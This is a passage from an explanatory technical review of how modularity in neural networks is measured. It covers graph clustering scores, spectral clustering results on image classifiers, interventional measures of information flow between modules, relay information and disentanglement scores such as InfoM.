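| One of the joining units moved to the other side | 0.122 | 0.700 |
| All six together | 0 | 0 |
| Every unit alone | −0.173 | 6 |

Anyone using the normalised cut has to fix the number of modules in advance, because a single module always gets a perfect score, as the third row shows. Q doesn't have this problem, but it is a poor way to compare networks. Ziv, Middendorf and Wiggins point out in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Network Modularity* that Q describes a particular division of the network, not the network itself. For perfectly separate modules of equal size, Q also depends on the number of modules. It is 0.5 for two and 0.9 for ten.

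If we choose a module at random, then choose one of its edge ends with probability proportional to the edge's strength, the chance that the edge leads out of the module is the normalised cut divided by the number of modules. For the triangles, this chance is one in seven.

### Spectral clustering

Finding the division with the lowest normalised cut is NP-hard, so spectral clustering solves an easier problem and rounds the answer to get a division.

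It begins with the normalised Laplacian, an operation on a list of numbers u that has one entry per unit:

(Lu)_i = u_i − Σ_j W_ij u_j / d_i.

W_ij is the strength of the edge between units i and j, and d_i is the total strength of unit i's edges. The operation replaces each unit's number with its difference from the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per unit, that the operation only multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is small, closely connected units must have similar numbers.

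The method then takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, where k is the desired number of modules. This gives each unit k numbers, which serve as its coordinates. Finally, the k-means algorithm sorts the points into k clusters by alternately assigning each point to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its points.

For the two triangles, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has the same value for every unit. The second eigenvalue is 0.20. Its eigenvector has values of 1, 1 and 0.59 for one triangle and −0.59, −1 and −1 for the other, so k-means separates the triangles. The third eigenvalue is much larger, at 1.17. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) uses the largest jump between successive eigenvalues to choose the number of modules, which correctly gives two here.

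### Clusters in trained image classifiers

Filan and colleagues applied spectral clustering to image classifiers in 2021, using 12 clusters in their main experiments. They got similar results when they repeated some of the experiments with 4, 7 or 10 clusters, but not with 2. Their simplest networks had four hidden layers of 256 units and learned to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Before training, the normalised cut was between 10.2 and 10.4, so an edge chosen as described above would leave its cluster about 86 percent of the time.

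A network might have a low cut only because it has a few large weights and many small ones. Each network's cut was therefore compared with the cuts found by clustering 50 random copies, made by shuffling the weights within each layer. Fully connected networks trained without a penalty on large weights reliably had a lower cut than 98 percent of their copies. So did large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Convolutional networks of the VGG design, trained on the smaller photographs of CIFAR-10, met this standard only with both dropout, which switches off random units during training, and pruning, which removed 90 percent of the weights.

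Pruning lowers the cut, but it lowers the cut of the shuffled copies almost as much. In a set of ten smaller networks, pruning lowered the average cut from 10.02 to 7.11, and the average for the shuffled copies from 10.04 to 7.43. Roughly nine tenths of the drop therefore came from having fewer connections, and the rest from where the remaining connections were. Only four of the ten pruned networks had a lower cut than all 50 of their shuffled copies.

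Some networks trained with a penalty on squared weights had a cut close to zero because small groups of units were almost disconnected from everything else. Filan retrained these networks until the problem went away, reasoning that the score did not describe most of the network. This seems fair, but it also shows that a network can score almost perfectly even if most of it is not divided into modules.

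The effect of dropout is clearest in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study that the 2021 work superseded. The earlier version used four clusters and 320 shuffled copies. Each row of the table covers ten pruned networks.

| Dataset | Dropout | Normalised cut | Shuffled copies | Networks below all their copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 |
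| MNIST | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 |

Dropout improved the score on every dataset, although one might expect it to make units rely on more of their neighbours. But the paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Even in the best row, an edge chosen at random in this way leaves its cluster 43 percent of the time.

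Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. They modified the method and measured the share of squared weight that stays inside clusters. With two clusters, a network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance, and a small language model gave similar results. Ordinary training evidently produces some clustering, but not enough to let one study the clusters in isolation.

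Clustering also doesn't show that the task itself has parts. In one of the 2020 experiments, networks memorised random labels for 3,000 images made of random pixels. After pruning, all ten networks had a lower cut than every shuffled copy, with an average of 1.88 against 2.01. Networks given 60,000 such images couldn't learn them, and were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Learning therefore seems to matter for clusterability, even when the labels are random. Filan also tried tasks with an obvious division, such as adding two digits shown in separate image channels. Those networks were somewhat more clusterable than networks shown two pictures of the same digit, but no simple theory predicted the results across all the datasets.

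### What the weights leave out

The graph leaves out biases, so it can include connections that carry no signal. Suppose a ReLU unit, which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise, has two inputs between 0 and 1, weights of 1 and a bias of −3. Its sum is never above −1, so it never fires, but its edges count in full and may appear to connect two groups that never exchange a signal. Filan excludes units that have lost all their weights to pruning, which doesn't catch this case. Biases may also help produce modules. The 2025 paper on training networks with Poisson noise, which depended on each unit's activity, concluded that biases and nonlinearity were probably essential for modules to emerge.

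Ignoring the signs of weights causes a similar error. If two units always have the same activation and connect to a third with weights of 1 and −1, their effects cancel, but the graph shows two strong edges.

Rescaling is a more serious problem. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change what the network computes, but it can change the normalised cut. For example, suppose a chain runs from an input through two ReLU units to an output, with three weights of 1 and no biases. Cutting it between the two units gives a normalised cut of 0.667. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10, then doing the reverse for the second unit, changes the weights to 10, 0.01 and 10. The normalised cut falls to 0.001.

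Filan fixes this by rescaling every hidden unit so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias add up to 2. Both versions of the chain then have a normalised cut of 0.919. The basic definition of the graph doesn't include this step. Filan applies it when training networks to be more clusterable, because training could otherwise improve the score by rescaling alone. Normalising gives rescaled versions of a network the same score, but that score still depends on the choice of 2 as the total. If the squares had to add up to 1 instead, both versions of the chain would score 0.667.

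### Whether the clusters have a function

Filan accepts that a low normalised cut doesn't show that clusters do anything distinctive. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tests whether they do. It clusters networks using either the weights or the correlations between activations, splits each cluster by layer, and compares each piece with 19 random groups of units of the same size from the same layer.

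The first test removed each cluster and measured how much accuracy fell and how unevenly the damage was spread over the image classes. The second searched for a single image that would activate the whole cluster as strongly as possible, on the theory that units which detect related features should respond to the same image. In the table, a value of 1 means the result was the same as for random groups of units. The clusters come from the graph of the whole network.

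| Network and graph | Loss of accuracy | Unevenness across classes | Response to one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on ImageNet, weights | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet, activations | 1.13 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, weights | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, activations | 0.93 | 0.68 | 1.33 |

Removing a typical cluster from the ImageNet network did more damage than removing random units, but in the CIFAR-10 network it did less. Even there, unusually many clusters were among the most damaging to remove, so Hod and colleagues recommend clustering to find groups worth studying. They found no sign that clusters specialize in particular classes. In every network they tested, removing a cluster spread the damage more evenly across classes, on average, than removing a random group of units.

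The strongest result in the last column should be discounted somewhat. Units with correlated activations tend to respond to the same images, so clusters built from those correlations are likely to do well on this test. Clusters built from weights don't have this advantage, and their scores were mostly close to 1.

### Clustering by behaviour instead of wiring

Grouping units by what they do can avoid some of the problems with using weights. Two units can be similar in this sense because they respond to the same inputs or because they have the same effects on the output. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) calls these upstream and downstream similarity and compares them in the same networks.

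They trained 270 networks to recognise MNIST digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. They varied the amount of dropout and the penalties on large weights. After discarding 21 networks with accuracy below 80 percent, they calculated four kinds of similarity for every pair of units in a layer. In the formulas, a_i is the activation of unit i, x_p is a pixel, y_o is an output, ℓ is the network's error, and angle brackets denote an average over test images.

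| Type | Two units are similar if | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | their activations vary together | \|cov(a_i, a_j)\| |
| Upstream | they are sensitive to the same pixels | \|⟨Σ_p (∂a_i/∂x_p)(∂a_j/∂x_p)⟩\| |
| Downstream | they affect the same outputs | \|⟨Σ_o (∂y_o/∂a_i)(∂y_o/∂a_j)⟩\| |
| Downstream | the effect of one on the error depends on the other | \|⟨∂²ℓ/∂a_i∂a_j⟩\| |

Each measure also had a normalised version to stop a few highly active units from dominating, making eight measures in all. Lange and colleagues treated the similarities as edge strengths and searched for the division of the units into clusters with the highest Q. Their program made a first division with eigenvectors, then improved it by moving randomly chosen units between clusters.

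They had expected all eight measures to give nearly the same clusters. Measures of the same type usually agreed well, but upstream clusters agreed little with downstream ones. The agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training, whereas much of the downstream pattern was already present in untrained networks. Training slightly narrowed the gap between the two types. A strong penalty on the absolute size of the weights produced moderate agreement between upstream clusters and some of the downstream ones.

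A network with four hidden units shows how upstream and downstream clusters can disagree. Units 1 and 2 copy one input, and units 3 and 4 copy another, independent input. One output adds units 1 and 3, and the other adds units 2 and 4. The upstream clusters are then {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the downstream clusters are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Each division has a Q of 0.5 on its own graph and −0.5, the lowest possible value, on the other. Clustering by the weights doesn't resolve the disagreement, because they connect the inputs, hidden units and outputs in a ring of eight, which can be cut in half in four equally good ways.

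Both divisions of the four units are valid, and which one to use depends on the researcher's purpose. The upstream division helps show what the units detect, while the downstream division helps predict which outputs will change if someone removes a unit. Lange and colleagues studied small networks, and they note that recognising digits may not have a meaningful modular solution, so upstream and downstream clusters might agree better on a task with clearer parts. They expect the mismatch to persist, but this has yet to be tested on larger networks.

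The experiment also suggests why dropout makes networks more clusterable. Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did, with little change in the number of clusters, although Lange and colleagues had predicted that it would lower Q by spreading functions over many units. Units within a cluster had become near-copies of one another, perhaps because a copy could then replace a unit that dropout had switched off. A high Q can therefore indicate redundant units instead of clusters with different functions.

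Comparing units in pairs also misses synergy. If two units are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a third unit that computes their XOR has zero covariance with either one. Every pair then has zero covariance, so covariance gives no basis for grouping the three.

When a network has well-separated groups of units, clustering can recover them. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) trained recurrent networks to reduce the information shared between two groups of units chosen in advance. A clustering algorithm then divided the units, without being given the groups, by maximizing the modularity of their activity correlations. Its division agreed with the chosen groups at 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In networks trained without this pressure, the agreement was 0.02, but the algorithm still returned a division, so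 getting clusters from an algorithm is not evidence that a network has modules.

The search also adds uncertainty. Ziv and colleagues generated 100 random graphs with four built-in modules and considerable noise. With their own method of dividing the graphs, Q was highest at four modules in 82 of them, but with an older method it was highest at anywhere from 18 to 89 modules. A single method can also produce different modules on different runs. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) deals with this by running its clustering algorithm 100 times and grouping the components that most often end up together. This makes the result more stable, but all 100 runs use the same graph, so they can't show whether a different definition of similarity would have produced different modules.

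## Information shared between modules and information sent

Clusters built from weights can include connections that carry no signal, and clusters built from correlations can group units that merely respond to the same thing. To study a module on its own, a researcher needs to know how many bits it receives from the other modules while the network runs. Mutual information doesn't isolate those bits, because it counts all the bits that two modules share, regardless of where they came from.

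CallumMcDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and Avery wrote a series of posts on how to measure modularity, introduced in *Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022). One of their examples is a network that counts both the ducks and the shadows in an image. Suppose that half of the images contain a duck, which always casts a shadow, and that an independently chosen half contain a tree, which casts another. The number of ducks and the number of shadows then share 0.5 bits of information. A network could do the two counts in two unconnected parts, and those parts would still share the 0.5 bits because ducks and shadows are correlated in the images.

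### Why conditioning on the input doesn't help

The usual remedy for a common cause is to condition on it. Call the two parts B and C (B no longer stands for a boundary), and let S be the whole input. As with leakage, the result is automatic in a network without randomness:

I(B;C|S) = 0

for any two parts, whether or not they are connected. Subtracting the information common to all three variables, I(S;B;C), from I(B;C) gives the same zero.

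Zero is the right answer for the ducks and shadows, but not when C relies on B. In another example from the series, the input is the number 345,789. B divides it by 3, and C adds the result, 115,263, to the original number. C doesn't do the division itself, so it could not produce its answer without B. The formula still gives zero for the information C gets from B, because the input determines what B will send, and information theory doesn't measure the computation needed to get from one number to another.

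Recurrent networks have a similar problem. Transfer entropy, a popular measure of flow between time series, is the information that one series' past gives about another's next value beyond what the second series' own past gives. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) discusses two series that copy each other at every step, like the swapping units described earlier. Each unit's value always equals its own value two steps before, so its past is enough to predict it and the transfer entropy is zero, even though a bit crosses in each direction at every step.

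### Changing one part and watching the other

In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006) compare the solution to putting dye in a river. If the water doesn't normally contain the dye, any found downstream must have come from where it was added. Similarly, if a researcher sets B to random values independent of the rest of the network, any information C has about those values must have come from B.

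CallumMcDougall and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind for neural networks. The researcher runs the network on its training data and records how often B takes each value. In another run on the same data, the researcher replaces B's value each time with one drawn at those frequencies, regardless of the input, and records how C responds. The information sent from B to C is then

I(B→C) = Σ_b P(b) Σ_c P(c|do(b)) log₂[P(c|do(b)) / P(c)],

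where do(b) means that the researcher has set B to b. Ordinary mutual information has the same formula with P(c|b) in place of P(c|do(b)).

The proposal takes P(c) from the normal run, which can make the information sent infinite even when B can only hold one bit. Suppose B copies an input bit and C computes the XOR of B and the same input bit. C is always 0 in the normal run, but when the intervention sets B at random, C is 1 half the time, and the formula divides by a probability of zero. Ay and Polani's measure is the same except that it uses the frequencies of C after the intervention, which keeps the result between 0 and 1 bit here. The figures below use their version.

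Three small networks show what the measure gets right and wrong. In each, the input is two independent fair coins, and B copies the first coin. In the first network, C copies B. In the second, C ignores B and copies the first coin directly. In the third, C is the XOR of B and the second coin.

| Bits | Shared, I(B;C) | Shared given the input, I(B;C\|S) | Sent, over all inputs together | Sent, for each input separately |
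|---|---|---|---|---|
| C copies B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C copies the first coin itself | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C = B XOR the second coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Mutual information can't distinguish the top two networks, because B and C are always equal in both. Randomising B does distinguish them, as the proposal was meant to do, because C changes with B in one network but not in the other.

The measure fails on the XOR network. Whatever value the researcher gives B, C is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because the second coin is random. The measured amount of information B sends to C is therefore zero, even though changing B always changes C. An interpretability researcher who relied on this result would conclude that C can be explained without B, which is wrong for every input.

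### Conditioning on the input after all

The repair is to randomise B as before but compare C's responses within each input:

I(B→C|S) = Σ_s P(s) Σ_b P(b) Σ_c P(c|do(b),s) log₂[P(c|do(b),s) / P̃(c|s)],

where P̃(c|s) is the average of P(c|do(b),s) over the values of B, weighted by P(b). In a deterministic network, this is simply the entropy of C's responses to one input as B varies, averaged over inputs. For the XOR network, every input gives two equally likely responses, so the result is 1 bit. The other two networks keep their correct scores.

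Conditioning on the input gave zero for every network before, but it works here only because B's random values don't depend on the input. If the researcher instead drew them from P(b|s), the distribution of B's values for a given input, B would have one possible value and couldn't vary. Janzing and colleagues find this fault in the conditional version of Ay and Polani's measure, where the measured flow from B falls to zero when B is an exact copy of another variable that the researcher has also set.

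Their own measure treats the connection from B to C as a wire. They imagine cutting the wire and feeding C an independent copy of B, which takes each value as often as B does but is unrelated to anything else. The strength of the connection is the relative entropy between C's normal behaviour and its behaviour after the cut. Relative entropy is a standard measure, in bits, of how far one probability distribution departs from another. In practice, researchers can make the independent copy by shuffling B's recorded values among the inputs. Resampling ablation does the same thing, so a researcher who already uses it has most of the data needed.

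Janzing and colleagues also prove when recordings alone are enough to measure a connection's strength. The strength of the connection from B to C equals the mutual information between B and C given C's other direct inputs, plus a term that is never negative and is zero when B is independent of those inputs. In the XOR network, C's other direct input is the second coin, which is independent of B, so conditioning on that coin gives the correct value, 1 bit. But inside a trained network, C's inputs will usually be related because they come from the same image or text. Conditioning then underestimates the influence, possibly as zero.

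### Which values to try

CallumMcDougall and colleagues were least certain about which values to give B, and how often. Using the normal frequencies measures how much influence B ordinarily has, while using the frequencies that maximise the result measures how much influence B could have. For the one-in-a-million trigger described earlier, the first choice gives almost 0 bits and the second gives 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues prefer the normal frequencies because these better reflect changes that often happen, and because estimates of the effect of rare values are unreliable. Normal frequencies are sensible for describing typical behaviour, but a search for hidden behaviour would need the maximising frequencies.

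When B contains several units, the researcher must also decide whether to shuffle them together or separately. Suppose B has two units that always agree, and C is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Shuffling B's states as wholes keeps the units in agreement, so C stays at 0 and the information sent is zero. Shuffling each unit separately makes them disagree half the time, and the information sent is 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues shuffle separately, because shuffling whole states would make cutting both wires appear to have no effect. The drawback is that B spends half its time in states it never normally enters.

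Changing even a single unit can give C a combination of inputs that never occurs in normal use. Ay and Polani describe two mechanisms that produce identical recordings. In both, B and another input to C always agree in normal use, and C copies them. If someone forces the two inputs to disagree, C still copies B under the first mechanism but outputs a random bit under the second. B sends 1 bit in the first case and 0.31 bits in the second, entirely because of situations the network never encounters. This difference matters to someone who plans to edit B, but much less to someone who only wants to explain what the network normally does.

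A researcher also has to decide whether to count information that travels by indirect routes. Ay and Polani describe a source that sends one bit directly to its target and another, independent bit through a third part. The total flow is 2 bits. If the researcher sets the third part as well, the flow falls to the 1 direct bit. The total flow is more useful for judging whether one module can be studied without the other, while the direct flow is more useful for working out how the modules are connected.

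### Scoring a division of the network

To score a whole network's modularity, CallumMcDougall and colleagues suggest dividing it in two in every possible way and measuring the information exchanged between the two parts each time. The division with the least exchange gives the modules. The score is the average exchange over all divisions divided by this minimum, so a network with an average of 6 bits and a minimum of 0.5 bits would score 12. Like Q, the score compares the chosen division with a baseline.

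This part of the proposal is only a sketch. A network made of two unconnected halves should have the highest possible score, but its minimum is zero, so the ratio is undefined. A network with one useless unit has the same problem, because cutting off that unit interrupts nothing. CallumMcDougall and colleagues expect very small parts to naturally send little information and propose a correction for size, but don't say what it should be. They also don't know how to handle parts that extend over several layers and send signals in both directions.

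Testing every division also takes too much computation. Even 20 units can be divided in two in 524,287 ways, and each division needs its own interventions. Suggested shortcuts are to estimate the average from a random sample of divisions, to look for the minimum with a genetic algorithm, and to use a measure that needs less computation for most of the search. Graph clustering could provide that measure if its results agree reasonably well with the information exchanged.

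CallumMcDougall and colleagues said they had no proof that their formula was right. It came from intuition and had given sensible answers in a thought experiment with coins, but they had not tested it on anything more complicated. They had also begun to doubt whether modules should be groups of neurons, and were considering directions in activation space instead. Saha and colleagues later found that they could separate tasks by ablation only after changing the axes, which suggests that this doubt was justified.

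In a later paper, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) start from the fact that many of a network's parameters play no part in its computation. They give a heuristic argument that modular networks should have more of this redundancy, and use the argument to derive a metric for finding modules. Instead of neurons, their method uses a new set of axes that removes some of the redundancy.

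### Groups of neurons that relay information

A strategy that requires fewer interventions is to measure information in recordings first, then intervene only where the measurements suggest. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021) reports some success with this approach. The experiments measured how information about several variables flowed through a trained network, then used the results to decide where to edit the network to suppress an unwanted behaviour while preserving a desired one. The application was fairness, but according to the paper, the method needs much more testing before anyone uses it to remove bias from real systems.

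Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, developed a measure for whole groups of neurons. They wanted to find which neurons in a hidden layer carry the information that a network uses to recognise a handwritten digit. Let E be the digit shown, O the network's answer, and M the states of the hidden neurons, which one divides into a candidate group M₁ and the remainder M₀. The relay information of the group is

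I_R = I(E;O;M₁|M₀) = I(E;O|M₀) − I(E;O|M₁,M₀).

If the hidden neurons together determine the answer, the last term is zero. Relay information is then the relation between digit and answer that the remaining neurons can't account for. For the whole hidden layer of a perfect classifier, it is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Hintze and Adami also define a version for each digit, which measures how much a group of neurons contributes to deciding whether the image shows that digit.

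Relay information depends on both the network's input and its output, so a neuron that responds to the digit but has no effect on the answer will usually have none. Measuring only the neuron's information about the input would not reveal that it has no effect. But because relay information is calculated from recordings, it can't always distinguish information a neuron sends from information it only shares. If a neuron with no connection to the output layer happens to copy a connected one, the two carry the same information, and the calculation can't show which of them affects the output.

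To find the important neurons, Hintze and Adami start with all of them. They calculate how much relay information would remain without each neuron, permanently remove the one that matters least, and repeat until one is left. For 20 neurons, this takes 210 calculations instead of the roughly one million needed to try every group. On a desktop computer, the search took about 30 seconds, while trying every group took about 24 hours. Fewer than 0.9 percent of groups had more relay information than the group of the same size found by the quick search, although redundancy can cause errors in the search.

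For the test, Hintze and Adami built a network whose modules were already known. They trained ten small networks, one for each digit, with two hidden neurons per network. They then placed the ten side by side, without further training, to make a network with 20 hidden neurons in which each pair was connected only to the output for its own digit. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network with 20 hidden neurons to recognise all ten digits. To calculate the information, they reduced each neuron's activation to one of two values.

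| | Built from ten detectors | Trained on all digits together |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the end of training | 98 percent for each detector | 96 percent |
| Where the search located each digit | In the correct pair of neurons, apart from noise | Spread over many neurons with no clear pattern |
| Variation in ablation damage explained | At least 75 percent | At least 45 percent |

The last row comes from a comparison with ablation. Hintze and Adami set groups of neurons to zero and measured the damage to the recognition of each digit. Removing a larger group tends to do more damage and remove more relay information, so their regression included both relay information and group size. Relay information predicted the damage better than group size did in both networks.

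The built network is a convincing positive control, showing that the measure can find modules when they exist and that ablation mostly confirms them. The measure and ablation agreed considerably less in the ordinary network, the kind researchers would want to analyse. Hintze and Adami attribute this to information being spread more widely, and many neurons with high relay information could be removed individually with little loss. They conclude that the ordinary network has no well-separated modules, and that any modules identified in it would overlap heavily. With 20 neurons and one task, the experiment provides little evidence about larger networks, but in this case learning to recognise ten digits was not enough to produce a separate group of neurons for each digit.

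### Training groups to share less information

Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, made shared information part of the training objective instead of measuring it afterwards. The paper is the preprint of the study in which clustering recovered two groups chosen in advance. Each group was half of the recurrent units. A second network estimated the mutual information between the two groups, and training penalised this estimate as well as the squared weights.

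Tomoda and colleagues trained 20 networks for each of two tasks. In the first, a network of 40 units had to remember two independent bits, each switched on or off by its own input pulses. In the second, a network of 100 units received the sum of two unrelated chaotic signals and had to separate them. All 20 memory networks succeeded with the information penalty, as did all 20 without it.

Two versions of Q show whether the groups had separated. Functional Q is calculated from the correlations between units' activations, and structural Q from the recurrent weights. With two equal groups, neither can exceed 0.5.

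| Average over 20 networks | Functional Q | Structural Q |
|---|---|---|
| Memory task | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Signal separation | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Signal separation, no penalty on weights | 0.38 | 0.01 |

All three rows include the information penalty. Without it, functional Q was −0.02 in the memory task and structural Q was −0.005 in signal separation, so the penalty caused the separation into modules.

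Functional separation came before structural separation in both tasks. In the memory task, functional Q rose quickly over the first 300 of 1,000 training steps, while structural Q rose more gradually. This result covers only the ten networks that eventually developed clear structural modules. The result for the signal separation task covers all 20 networks and shows the same order with more variation.

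Tomoda and colleagues suggest that functional specialisation probably drives the change in structure. The fact that functional Q rose first is weak evidence for this on its own, because the penalty acts directly on activations and reaches the weights only through them. Training can change what units do only by changing weights, so the early rise in functional Q means modest changes in the weights were enough to separate the groups' activity. The bottom row of the table also shows that functional separation doesn't have to lead to structural separation. The penalty on weights seems to have later weakened connections that the groups no longer needed.

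Minimising mutual information can produce a network in which one group does the whole task. Tomoda and colleagues present one such network as representative of the ten memory networks without clear structural modules. One of its groups had lost most of its connections and produced mainly noise, so it shared little information with the other group, which remembered both bits. Tomoda and colleagues describe all ten networks as functionally specialised, but the groups in this example did not divide the task. Low mutual information between two groups should therefore be checked against what each group does.

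Both tasks also suit the method because their contents are independent, so two groups can specialise completely and share no information. If a network counted ducks in one half and shadows in the other, the halves would share 0.5 bits even if no signal passed between them, and the penalty would push the network to distort one of the counts or move both into the same half. The penalty can also fail to detect real dependence, since in the XOR network C relies on B for every input while the two share 0 bits.

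Testing what the groups send each other would require disturbing one and observing the other. In a follow-up on signal separation, *Mutual information minimization enhances noise robustness and induces fault containment*, Tomoda and Yamaguti (2026) found that networks trained with the penalty were as accurate as before and tolerated more noise in their input. They also report that the separation limits the spread of faults between groups, as one would expect if the groups had come to depend less on each other.

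## Separate neurons for separate factors and tasks

Groups of units can keep their activity separate without modular wiring, as they did in the signal-separation experiment by Tomoda and colleagues. A network is separable to the extent that different neurons represent different contents, however densely those neurons are connected. Suppose every hidden neuron in an image network receives all the pixels and sends its output to every neuron in the next layer. Half the hidden neurons could still respond only to an object's colour and the other half only to its shape. Clustering the neurons by the absolute size of their weights might miss this division because it ignores the weights' signs.

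The contents may be factors, meaning properties that vary from one input to the next, or tasks, meaning things the network does with its inputs. Researchers mostly use information measures for factors and ablation for tasks.

### Scoring neurons by the factors they carry

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, proposed a score called InfoM, which is highest when each neuron is informative about only one factor. Let F_i be factor i and M_j the activation of neuron j. The first step is to find what share of each factor's entropy each neuron accounts for:

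n_ij = I(F_i;M_j) / H(F_i).

For each neuron, one then divides the largest share by the sum of all its shares. The ratio is 1 for a neuron that is informative about a single factor, and 1/k for one that is equally informative about all k factors. InfoM is the average ratio over the m active neurons, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

InfoM = [(1/m) Σ_j (max_i n_ij / Σ_i n_ij) − 1/k] / (1 − 1/k).

Related factors cause a problem. If one neuron copies the first of the linked coins described earlier, it is also slightly informative about the second, although the second coin has no effect on it. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, remove this effect by conditioning on all the other factors:

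c_ij = I(F_i;M_j|F_rest) / H(F_i|F_rest).

Conditional InfoM uses c_ij in place of n_ij. The table compares the two scores for a pair of neurons and two factors, each with two equally likely values.

| What the neurons carry | InfoM | Conditional InfoM |
|---|---|---|
| One factor each, factors independent | 1 | 1 |
| One factor each, factors related like the linked coins | 0.57 | 1 |
| The sum and the difference of independent factors | 0 | 0 |
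| Both carry the XOR of independent factors | Undefined | 0 |

Conditioning also handles XOR neurons. Their ordinary ratio is zero divided by zero, but their conditional score correctly marks them as mixed.

Neither score measures how much information a neuron carries. A neuron with a thousandth of a bit about colour and none about shape counts as perfectly specialised. A high score also doesn't mean that each factor has only one neuron, since ten neurons could all encode the same factor. Hsu and colleagues measure that separately, with a score called compactness.

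The scores also depend on having the right list of factors. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal keeping track of three objects whose positions were correlated. Each neuron in the trained network encoded the position of one object. But an experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would find neurons that seemed to respond to both but actually encoded the third.

Being able to read a factor from a network as a whole is poor evidence that the factor has its own neurons. Hsu and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that reconstruct their input from a small set of internal variables, on four collections of images with known factors such as shape, colour and lighting. An ordinary autoencoder had an average InfoM of 0.40. Limiting each internal variable to ten possible values and strongly penalising large weights raised this to 0.76, but a measure of how well a linear readout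 could recover the factors barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.84.

### Why missing combinations produce mixed neurons

Dorrell and colleagues show that, under certain constraints, whether a network gives two factors separate neurons or mixes them depends on whether the factors can take their extreme values in every combination. The factors do not have to be statistically independent to get separate neurons.

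The proof concerns a linear autoencoder that reconstructs its factors exactly. Its activations cannot be negative, and training minimises the squared activations and squared weights. These constraints imitate the brain, where firing rates cannot be negative and activity uses energy.

Suppose two uncorrelated factors, F₁ and F₂, each range from −1 to 1 with an average of 0. A mixed neuron that represents both has the activation F₁ + F₂ + b, where the bias b is just large enough to prevent negative values. Its average squared activation is ⟨F₁²⟩ + ⟨F₂²⟩ + b², where angle brackets denote averages. Two separate neurons have activations F₁ + 1 and F₂ + 1, and their average squared activations add up to ⟨F₁²⟩ + ⟨F₂²⟩ + 2. The mixed neuron therefore has a lower average squared activation than the two separate neurons combined if b² is less than 2.

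The bias b has to be 2 if F₁ and F₂ are ever both −1, and the mixed neuron is then less efficient than separate neurons. Otherwise, a smaller bias may be enough. In the table, each factor can be −1, 0 or 1, and the combinations that occur are equally likely.

| Combinations that occur | Information the factors share (bits) | b² for a mixed neuron | Cheaper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 0 | 4 | Separate |
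| Both factors 0, or both at an extreme | 0.72 | 4 | Separate |
| At least one factor 0 | 0.42 | 1 | Mixed |

The factors share more information when they reach their extremes together than when at least one is always 0, but only the latter favours mixing them in the same neurons. Ranking the two cases by a measure of dependence such as mutual information would therefore wrongly suggest that the first favours mixing more.

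The general rule for uncorrelated factors with this range can be pictured by plotting every combination that occurs as a point and stretching a rubber band around the points. The best code uses separate neurons exactly when the band encloses the circle of radius 1. Removing the tip of a corner has no effect if the band stays outside the circle, but if the band cuts into the circle, the best code mixes the factors. When the factors are correlated, the circle becomes an ellipse. Dorrell and colleagues confirmed the rule's precision by constructing a dataset in which removing a single point switched the best code from separate to mixed.

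They then tested whether nonlinear networks follow the same pattern. In one experiment, a network with 25 hidden neurons received a 9 × 9 image with a single lit pixel, and had to output which of nine regions contained the pixel ("where") and its position within that region ("what"). When "what" and "where" were independent, each hidden neuron encoded only one of them. Removing combinations of the two along the diagonals had little effect, even when this took one data point from each corner. Removing more than one point from a single corner produced neurons that encoded both. An autoencoder trained on images of a robot arm behaved similarly.

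Recurrent networks that had to produce two oscillating signals mixed them in the same neurons when one frequency was exactly twice the other. At that ratio, the slower wave reaches its minimum just as the faster one reaches its maximum, so they are never both at their lowest. The networks used separate neurons when the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, because such signals eventually come close to every combination of values. They also did so for ratios such as 3 to 2, where some combinations are missing but those with both signals near an extreme are sufficiently covered.

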